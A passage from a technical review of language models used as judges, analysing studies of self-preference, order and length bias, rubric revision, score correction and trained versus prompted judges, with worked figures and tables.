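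Subtracting the second figure from the first doesn't seem to remove a general preference for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline counts every pair of other models' answers both ways round, so a judge's preference for a style helps one answer as much as it hurts the other and cancels out in the baseline. The subtraction does remove the effect of verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but Claude's result could still mean that it prefers a style it doesn't write in.

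### Labels that name the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having models judge sets of story elements instead of prose. Ten models each produced 30 sets by choosing 20 elements, such as events or characters, from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had chosen a set half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

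Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than other models' sets, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best. Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower. Adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero without two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores. Such a judge can seem to favour its own work if the other judges think that work is poor.

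The researchers then took sets that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The self-label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the other label, and the set's actual source made no difference. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for the rest. On research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

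Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they swapped the labels on pairs of summaries. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSUM, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail. In the medical study, however, naming the author of every answer reduced the average bias only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. One possible reason for the difference is that a model may not know its own version name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous.

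Chae and colleagues show that telling a judge in the prompt whose work it is reading can create a bias. Their design deliberately excludes any bias towards a model's own prose, so their results don't rule one out.

### Rubrics with checkable answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favour their own outputs even when the rubric is precise. They used yes/no criteria that a program could check, such as whether a response contains commas. They measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the average rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

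On simple instructions, the ratios for 12 judges ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. The ratios varied much more on programming problems, where the judge had to say whether a program would pass a given test. They were 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20.

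A strong model fails mainly on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. The researchers therefore grouped the problems by how often the 12 judges were right. In the hardest group, GPT-oss-120B's ratio dropped to 1.1, so difficulty explains much of its result. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, but problems that are hard for the average judge are not always hard for GPT-5. A closer equivalent of the January control would compare GPT-5's verdicts on its own faulty programs with its verdicts on other models' faulty programs for the same problems.

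The most likely explanation for GPT-5's result is a shared misreading of the task, rather than favouritism. If a program fails because its author misread the task, a judge that misreads it the same way will predict that the program passes.

The researchers also tested medical conversations, using partly subjective criteria and the judgments of a five-model panel as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of four to five points out of 100, while the Llama judges were harsher on their own failures than on other models'.

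### Which biases cancel in self-selection

A uniform bonus for a model's own text, like the fixed bonus for machine-written stories, doesn't change the ranking when every candidate receives it. GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage of nearly three places would disappear in a list containing only its own answers, because they can't all move up. A label saying that the judge wrote every candidate wouldn't change the ranking either.

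A judge's bonus for its own text can still matter in some cases. On a scale that stops at 10, a two-point bonus turns scores of 8, 9 and 10 into a three-way tie. When the judge compares each answer with a fixed standard, as an agent does when it judges whether its own work is finished, a bonus lets more wrong answers pass. The bonus may also vary between answers. Chae and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal that judges favour text to which they assign a high probability. Such a judge would favour the most typical of a model's own samples, which helps only if typical answers are better.

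When a model chooses among its own answers, blindness to its own kind of error does not cancel out, because it raises the scores of only the wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this blindness in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers when asked in a fresh conversation whether each answer was correct. Even if they also accepted every correct answer, keeping only the accepted answers would multiply the odds of a correct one by only 1/0.71, or about 1.4. A model that was right 30% of the time could reach 38% at best.

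Each model also judged the other five models' wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. If the odds were four times higher, a judge that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept 80% of its own. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time.

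The January objection seems to apply here too. Other models' wrong answers include some to questions that the judge can answer correctly, and it can easily reject those. So the higher odds may come from the questions rather than from authorship. The cause doesn't matter for self-selection, because a model that selects among its own answers always faces the questions it finds hard, and accepting a wrong answer does the same damage either way. The raw rate of 71% is therefore the relevant one, and the controlled difference matters mainly for comparing models fairly.

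Errors also overlap between different models. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were and found that a judge accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled its own. This similarity is greatest when a model judges its own samples.

A model can be better at finding errors in its own work than in another model's. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own and one another's solutions to difficult maths problems, in which human experts had marked every step as right or wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may only mean that its errors were harder to find.

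### Order and length

Order bias remains when a model chooses among its own outputs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between texts by people and by models, and found no detectable extra preference for the judging model's own text. The order of the texts decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%. In the four cases that allowed the comparison, order decided 42% of the choices when the judging model's own text was in the pair and 41% when it was not.

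Current judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins differed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The favoured position also varies. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first response on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second in *BayesJudge* (2026). Its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries. In 794 of these pairs it chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one it chose whichever came first in both orders.

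*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found in multiple-choice tests that larger models are generally less affected by position bias, and *Selecting or Solving?* found the same when models chose among sampled answers. Strong judges can still be inconsistent on long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order changed, compared with the 50% expected from random verdicts.

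In self-selection, order bias reduces the gain from judging but doesn't systematically favour bad answers. The samples are in no particular order, so a choice that depends on position amounts to a random pick. Shuffling the candidates and averaging several verdicts removes much of the bias but requires more model calls.

Length bias is harder to remove than position bias, because reordering answers does not change their length. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since they can be more complete. *PRIMEAPE* provides a cleaner test, using pairs of responses that people called equally good. When the judge preferred one of the pair, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. However, two of the smaller judges favoured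 long responses slightly less than people did. If a judge does favour length, the problem grows with the number of samples.

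## Experiments that change only the prompt

A judge model's instructions are much easier to change than its weights, and a small change can have a large effect on its ratings. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT rate summaries and chat responses that people had already rated. When the prompt allowed only a number, ChatGPT's ratings of the summaries' coherence had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings. When the prompt required an analysis first, the correlation was 0.64. The same change raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.73 for ratings of whether a chat response used the background facts supplied with it.

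Better reasoning can't fully account for these results. ChatGPT also did well when it gave the number first and explained it afterwards (0.56 and 0.58), although the explanation couldn't have influenced a number already given. Chiang and Lee suggest that when a model has to explain its rating afterwards, it gives one that is easier to justify. Averaging may also have contributed. Each rating was the mean of 20 samples, so a prompt that made the samples vary more would have produced finer scores. Consistent with this, a prompt that allowed only a number did much worse at a low temperature, where samples vary less, while results for the prompts that asked for explanations hardly changed.

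Having the model write its own evaluation steps was less useful. It raised the correlation for coherence from 0.34 to 0.45 but lowered it for background facts from 0.36 to 0.31, and the steps often just paraphrased the instructions. By default, current reasoning models analyse a question before answering it, so they may already get most of the benefit that ChatGPT got from explanations.

### Finer scores, repeated judgments and separate criteria

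*LLM-as-a-Verifier* gets finer scores from the judge's probabilities. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a task and two attempts at it by an AI agent, then scores both attempts. An ordinary judge reports only the most probable score. The new method averages all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, the judge gives the first attempt a 5 with probability 0.6, a 4 with probability 0.3 and a 3 with probability 0.1. For the second attempt, the probabilities of the same scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An ordinary judge would give both attempts a 5, while the new method gives the first 4.5 and the second 4.3.

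The full method uses 20 score levels, repeats the evaluation eight times and asks about three criteria separately: whether the attempt meets all the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs show errors. The final score is

R = (1/CK) × Σ p(v) × v,

where the sum runs over the score levels v, the C criteria and the K repeats.

A tournament then picks the winner. The program arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that every attempt appears once in each position. The judge then compares every attempt with the few that did best in the ring. Each comparison splits one point between two attempts according to the difference in their scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the example, the rescaled scores are 0.875 and 0.825, and the first attempt gets 1/(1 + e^(−0.05)) = 0.51 of the point. Even a perfect score against the lowest possible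 one gets only 0.73, so the result is closer to an average of score differences than a count of wins. The tournament's main benefit is that it needs fewer comparisons. In a test with 20 attempts per task, comparing every pair led to a success rate of 67.4%, and the tournament reached 66.2% with about a third of the comparisons. A random pick succeeded 52.6% of the time.

The researchers tested the other steps on 200 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. They measured accuracy as how often the judge scored a successful attempt higher than a failed attempt at the same task. Using the probabilities of 20 scores instead of only the most probable score raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Evaluating 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Both comparisons seem to end at the same setting, so the two gains overlap. Accuracy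 was 75.2% to 76.4% when the judge used a single criterion and 78.3% when it used all three.

Much of the advantage over an ordinary judge comes from how the researchers counted ties. The ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons, and each tie counted as a failure. But a selector can choose at random between tied attempts and be right half the time. We can check how much this matters using the results of a second test. In one version, GPT-5.5 analysed the attempts and gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10. In the other, it passed its analysis to Gemini, because OpenAI does not reveal GPT-5.5's token probabilities. The fourth column below adds half of the ties to GPT-5.5's correct verdicts.

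| Evaluations averaged | Whole numbers: correct (%) | Whole numbers: tied (%) | Whole numbers with coin flips (%) | Finer scores: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 10.9 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 7.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| 16 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 81.6 | 81.2 |

When coin flips break the ties, whole numbers did slightly better than the finer scores. The comparison puts the finer scores at a slight disadvantage because they came from a weaker model, but the result was similar when Gemini did all the judging. The average of 16 whole-number verdicts was correct about 75% of the time and tied 5.5% of the time, which also comes to roughly 77.5% with ties broken by coin flips.

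Finer scores can still be informative. In one case, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. Both attempts produced a faster query, but only one properly checked the new output against the original. Gemini's evaluations described this difference as slight. Over 100 evaluations, its whole-number scores tied 88 times and favoured the correct attempt 12 times, which is equivalent to 56% accuracy if coin flips break the ties. Averaging over the same five scores favoured the correct attempt 69 times, and using 20 levels did so 77 times. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so typical gains are probably smaller.

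The full method also helped Qwen 3.6 35B judge which of two robots, shown on video, had made more progress. Its accuracy was 87.4%, against 70.8% with ordinary scores and 81.4% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on robot data. Breaking ties by coin flip can't explain all of the gain over ordinary scores, because even if every miss by the ordinary judge had been a tie, coin flips would have raised its accuracy only to 85.4%.

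In the selection experiments, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one attempt per task. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, the chosen one 86.5% and oracle selection 92.1%. The judge closed 38% of the gap between a single attempt and the oracle, but this was only three more tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, three different models each made one attempt at each of 500 real software issues. Their average success rate was 76.1%, compared with 78.2% for the chosen attempts and 84.4% for the oracle, so the judge closed 25% of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a much weaker model than GPT-5.5, so the Terminal-Bench gain probably did not come from the judge being able to solve tasks that the writer couldn't.

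These results come from a separate judge and do not show how much the new scoring adds to selection. A smaller set of experiments included an ordinary judge for comparison. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy was 71.5% without selection, 83.3% with an ordinary judge and 90.0% with the full method. The ordinary judge also produced more than half of the full method's gain on a second mathematics competition and on software issues, with about half as many judging calls. The researchers did not report majority-vote results for the mathematics problems. In the test closest to self-selection, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed several actions at each step of a task, and presumably the same model judged them. Success rose from 48.7% with one proposal to 55.7% with nine.

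### Rubrics revised to favour expert writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like a preference for machine-written text in models' judgments of academic writing. Averaging would not remove such a preference. The researchers took computer science papers, removed one section (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote and judged the replacements. The judges compared each pair in both orders and preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The sample was small, since these percentages match 33 and 44 out of 52 sections.

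Standard rubrics made the preference stronger. When a model wrote a rubric for each paper and the judge scored both sections against it, the model's section won every time. The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so sections written to summarise the whole paper scored well.

Li and colleagues then revised the instructions for writing rubrics without changing the judge's weights. In each round, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the rubrics and used them to score both the experts' sections and its own. A second model, Kimi K2.6, received the scores and the judge's short reasons, with the worst cases first, and rewrote the instructions to increase the experts' lead over Muse Spark. The scores and reasons covered 32 sections of eight papers, but Kimi K2.6 was not given the text of the sections.

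The researchers checked each round on 20 sections from five other papers. At first, the experts' sections scored 4.2 points lower than the model's on a ten-point scale. In the best of the seven rounds, they scored 2.8 points higher, mainly because the model's average score had fallen from 7.6 to 2.7. Choosing the best round somewhat overstates the improvement, but the experts' sections were already ahead by the fourth round.

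Under the revised instructions, an abstract that describes methods or gives exact results can get at most half marks on a criterion. The abstract of *LLM-as-a-Verifier* lists four exact benchmark scores, so it would do badly. This rule seems too strict as a general standard for abstracts, even if it separated these experts from this model.

### Whether the revised rubrics measure quality

The procedure assumes that the experts' sections were better, but Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they were. They had a language model, Muse Spark, rate 400 papers for writing quality and used the 13 with the highest ratings. Some of the judges' original preferences for the models' sections may therefore have been correct. A parallel experiment on fiction is less open to this problem because it used novels by Nobel and Pulitzer prize winners. With the unrevised rubrics, the judges already scored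 the novelists 0.2 points higher than the models, and revision increased that lead to 2.8 points.

The rubrics might also detect human authorship instead of quality. To test this, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6's sections with human papers of low, medium and high quality. The human papers led by 0.37, 0.95 and 1.39 points, respectively. If the rubrics detected only authorship, the lead would have been about the same in each group. But even the low-quality papers beat GPT-5.6, so authorship may account for part of the lead. The quality groups also seem to be based on a model's ratings.

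A training run gives a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-27B to write paper sections, with a larger Qwen model scoring its attempts against the revised rubrics. They revised the rubrics again after each round to separate the experts from the newly trained model. They used the first two sets for training and kept the third for testing. GPT-5.6 judged the final results, which are on a scale where the experts' writing scores 10:

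| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Eight of the ten models in the full comparison scored above the experts on the second rubrics. If those rubrics measured writing quality in general, and the experts really were better, the experts should have stayed ahead. The rubrics seem instead to have captured the faults of the partly trained Qwen, which scored only 7.0 on them. Qwen had scored 10.4 before it was trained on the first rubrics, which shows the danger of training on a single set. The second round of training reversed that drop, and the score on the unused third set rose from 8.4 to 9.6, so some of the improvement carried over.

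The authors also compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the trained Qwen 16 times and the untrained one twice. This is too lopsided to be luck, and it suggests that the rubrics reward something these readers value. It is also indirect evidence about selection, because the training scored 16 attempts from the same model against one another. But the readers had developed the method themselves, and they might have recognised the untrained model's habit of summarising the whole paper. They also didn't compare either model's sections with the human originals, so we can't tell whether the experts' sections were better.

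Even with improved rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B, a weak judge, scored a model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the human-written ones on average. In early trials without a length limit, models wrote sections up to three times as long as the originals, which tended to inflate their scores.

### Correcting scores with a few human ratings

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, leave the judge alone and adjust its scores afterwards. They assume that

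judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the text,

where the features might be length, tone or the amount of bold type. The scores here are underlying values that the method infers from the probabilities of the possible ratings. A regression on human ratings estimates β and γ, and the researchers can then work backwards from the judge's score to the likely human one.

They tested six judges, including GPT-4.1 and two models already trained for judging, on rubric scores and on votes from Chatbot Arena. The correction used between 20 and 320 human ratings and no text features, and it was more accurate than the raw scores. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, so ratings given a 70% chance occurred closer to 70% of the time. An ordinary logistic regression did about as well on the Arena votes but worse on the rubric scores. Putting rated examples in the prompt did poorly by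 comparison, although in the role-play study six examples from the same conversation had helped considerably on overall quality.

However, the simple correction usually doesn't affect the choice among separately scored outputs. Without text features, the method can only stretch, shift or relabel the scores, so it can't change their order if β is positive.

Correcting for text features such as length can change the order of the answers. On the rubric scores, GPT-4.1's estimated γ for length was about −0.4, meaning it gave longer answers less credit than people did. Suppose it scores a short answer 2.0 and a long one 1.9, and the long answer is one standard deviation longer. Removing the length effect adds 0.4 to the long answer's relative score, which puts it ahead. But Maia Polo and colleagues got most of their improvement without such features.

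All six judges gave length less weight than people did on both datasets. This seems to conflict with *PRIMEAPE*, in which judges usually picked the longer of two responses that people had called equally good. The results may differ because the regression holds other features fixed, such as bold type, which the judges overvalued on the Arena votes. A general penalty for long answers could move some judges further from human ratings.

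### Combining samples instead of choosing one

A model can also combine its samples into a new answer. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, put three of a model's answers into a prompt and had the same model write a new one. They compared this with choosing one of the three and with a majority vote. The vote used four answers so that each method took four model calls. The table gives the percentage correct on competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and basic programming (MBPP).

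| Model and task | Single answer | Choose one | Majority vote | Combine | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 29.3 | 31.3 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, MATH | 76.5 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, GPQA | 32.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPQA | 41.1 | 38.4 | 40.4 | 42.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | 55.2 | 53.2 | – | 55.2 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, MBPP | 73.2 | 72.6 | – | 74.2 | 78.6 |

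Combining beat choosing in every row, by between one and four points. On grade-school maths, the vote did very slightly better than combining for both models. Combining had its largest advantage over choosing when only one of the three answers was correct. It could also produce a correct answer when all three were wrong, which no selector can do, so oracle selection is not an upper limit on its accuracy.

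The researchers explain the result by suggesting that models write better than they judge, because their training includes little practice at judging. But combining answers also requires judgment, since the model has to decide which parts of each to trust. For grade-school maths, the prompt told the model to consider whether the answers were consistent, so it may have been taking an informal vote. The models also date from 2024, and the later reasoning models in *GenSelect* beat a majority vote by choosing among answers, so poor judging may now be less of a problem.

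The case for combining answers is strongest where voting is impossible, but the evidence there is more limited. On AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, GPT-4o mini's combined answers beat a reference model's 55.9% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the answers it chose. GPT-4 judged the answers, so people might not agree. More samples don't always help. Llama 3's combined answers on competition maths were best with five samples and became slightly worse with more, perhaps because the prompt grew too long for it.

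### Which gains needed human data

Asking for explanations, averaging probabilities, repeating judgments and combining samples all helped without any human ratings, although people wrote the prompts and chose the criteria. These methods seem to make better use of a judge's existing ability to evaluate answers, but they don't give it information about what people want.

Revising rubrics and correcting scores both used small amounts of human data, and neither required a change to the judge's weights. The rubric revision used 32 expert sections, and the score correction used as few as 20 ratings. Only the ratings record what people thought of particular answers. For the rubrics, the researchers specified which text should win, and the optimiser would presumably have favoured bad writing if they had specified that instead, so the revised rubrics are only as trustworthy as the choice of experts.

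## Direct comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned judges

Many comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned judges use a different model for each, which makes it harder to tell how much of a gain came from fine-tuning. A few recent experiments use the same model for both, or give several methods the same labels, and so show more clearly what training adds.

### Training objectives

A reward model, with its added scoring layer, learns to give the output people preferred a higher score, r, than another output for the same prompt. The standard loss, which Stiennon and colleagues used for their summaries, is

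loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference in scores into the probability that the model gives to people's actual choice. If the preferred output scores 2 and the other scores 1, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Because only differences between scores for the same prompt count, this objective suits best-of-N. It doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, so they may be a poor guide to whether even the best sample is good enough.

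A judge can also learn to write its verdict, with or without reasons. Training then raises the probability of a target text, just as when a model learns to write answers. But people often record which text they prefer without recording why. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, lacked reasons for a collection of edited paragraphs, so they got a few sample explanations from two professional writers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the rest in the same manner. These explanations are plausible but may not be the editors' actual reasons.

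Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The judge writes its own reasoning and verdict several times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B this way to rate two solutions to a problem from 0 to 10. The reward converts each rating v into a probability p = 0.1 + 0.08v, then gives log p if the solution is correct and log(1 − p) if it is wrong. A rating of 9 earns −0.20 for a correct solution and −1.71 for a wrong one, while a rating of 5 earns −0.69 either way. An unsure judge therefore does better with a middling rating than with an extreme one.

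### Expert edits as training data

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained several judges of writing quality. Expert writers had edited 1,282 paragraphs written by language models to remove clichés and other faults, and each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained the judges on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, treating the edited version as the better one. They then tested trained and prompted judges on the Writing Quality benchmark, which contains 4,729 comparisons from five datasets.

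Of the five datasets, Synthetic Mirror pairs human writing with machine writing, and Style Mimic pairs a passage by an award-winning author with a student's imitation of it. Art or Artifice contains longer texts by people and models. LAMP comes from the same source as the training data. LM Arena consists of votes by ordinary users on models' responses, while experts judged the other four. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each judge agreed with the human label.

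| Judge | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained with explanations | 100.0 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained without them | 88.1 | 45.1 | 71.7 | 35.6 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Detector of machine-written text | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
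| o3, prompted | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork 8B, general reward model | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with five examples | 39.5 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

The best judge, at 74%, was ModernBERT, a small model that doesn't generate text. Most of the prompted models averaged near or below the 50% expected from guessing.

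GPT-4o's 7.5% accuracy on Synthetic Mirror is too low to be the result of guessing. It could evidently tell human text from machine text and preferred the machine text, so reversing its verdicts would have made it 92.5% accurate. Its standard must have differed from the experts', and a judge can correct that kind of error without learning much about prose. The detector of machine-written text scored 100% on these pairs without any training on writing quality, so the human text must be the labelled winner in every pair, and a judge can score 100% just by recognising it.

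The fine-tuned ModernBERT judge averages ten points higher than OpenAI's o3, but its whole lead comes from Synthetic Mirror and LAMP. On the other three datasets, o3 averages 71% and ModernBERT 66%. Still, prompted models scored only 38% to 41% on LAMP, while nearly all the trained judges scored more than 70%, so the training did teach them what LAMP's editors wanted.

It is less clear that the trained judges needed fine-tuning to learn it. They had 1,000 edited pairs to learn from, while the prompted models had none or five. Five examples raised GPT-4o's average from 41% to 54%, and more examples brought no further gain. Nobody tried turning the edits into a detailed rubric for the prompted models. The study also has no results for Llama before training, so we can't measure the effect of training on that model. The training method does matter, since including explanations raised Llama's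 average by almost 13 points even though it saw them only during training.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used ModernBERT to choose among revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, fine-tuned on the experts' edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded any revision that ModernBERT scored below the draft. Nine professional writers, three per set, ranked the draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision without seeing the scores.

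The judge's favourite revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing well among the revisions. The writers preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the judge only 55% of the time.

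This is some of the best evidence that a trained judge can choose between similar pieces of writing in a way experts approve of. However, no prompted judge chose from the same revisions. Prompted models did badly on LAMP, which suggests they would have chosen worse, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### General reward models on creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models trained for other purposes are better judges of writing than prompted models. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, covering genres from poetry to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest for creativity and style on a four-point scale. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators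 agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

The 14 prompted judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, and the seven reward models 58.2%. Most of this modest difference comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. It scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Without it, the reward models' average falls to about 54.5%, barely above the prompted judges' average.

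Ying and colleagues attribute the high score to reasoning before the verdict, but two other reward models from the same series also reason first, and they averaged 54% and 63% across the two languages. Reasoning did not help the prompted judges much either, as o3 scored only 48% in English. The two best prompted models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 69% and 66% in English, better than every reward model except the top one. Whether a judge has been trained is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do.

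The four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, slightly below the prompted judges. One of them, AceMath, came from a project on mathematics, so its poor results are unsurprising. AceMath and one of the Skywork models also have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which is very unlikely for two unrelated models, so the data may contain an error.

The paper also emphasizes how erratic the judges were, with one model's accuracy ranging from 22% on one genre to 82% on another. Some of these figures come from very few pairs. The percentages for Chinese poetry are consistent with a total of about 11 pairs, and those for English scripts with 23, so large swings could easily be due to chance.

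The results from the two benchmarks are reasonably consistent. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained judges on expert opinions about writing, and the judges improved most on the same kind of comparison. The reward models on WritingPreferenceBench had mostly learned from other kinds of judgment, and their advantage over prompted judges was small.

### The same model with and without training

*Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in training a model to judge its own answers without changing its original weights. The researchers trained only soft prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors that take the place of words in the prompt. One soft prompt improved the model's answers, and another taught it to label those answers correct or wrong. The training labels came from comparing the model's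 answers with reference answers.

As in Ren and colleagues' study, the aim was selective generation, and the measure was how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model reached 51% with an ordinary self-evaluation prompt and 76% with the learned one. The answer's probability alone already gave 74%, and combining it with the learned score gave 80%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the learned score did worse than the probability (76% against 82%), but the combination was again best, at 84%.

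OPT was not trained as an assistant, so it may not have understood the ordinary prompt. Even the 30-billion-parameter version scored 51% on CoQA with that prompt. The comparison therefore overstates what a current model would gain from training.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tested the idea again with recent models. They used 9,615 shopping-chatbot responses that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Four models from the Qwen and Llama families judged a further 1,941 responses under three conditions: a short rubric, the longer guideline that the human raters had used, and the short rubric plus 32 learned vectors. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement.

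The learned vectors beat both written prompts for all four models on all three qualities. Some large improvements started from scores far below zero, which suggest that the model was not doing the task as intended. The smallest Qwen model, for example, rose from −0.76 to 0.75 on bias. With the short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54 on toxicity, partly because it used the scale backwards. Reversing its ratings would have given 0.39.

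For the two larger models, the raters' guideline fixed most of this without any labels. On toxicity, it raised Qwen 3.5 9B from −0.40 to 0.76 and Llama 3.1 8B from −0.54 to 0.64. The guideline was much less reliable for bias and personalisation, where it helped some models and hurt others. Ratings may be more useful than instructions for those qualities because it is hard to write down how much use of a customer's profile is too much.

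Qwen 3.5 9B with the learned vectors also agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. That comparison favors Qwen because the GPT models received only the short rubric. Janusko and colleagues also picked the better of two training runs for each model by its score on the test set, though repeated runs suggest that most of the gains were not due to luck.

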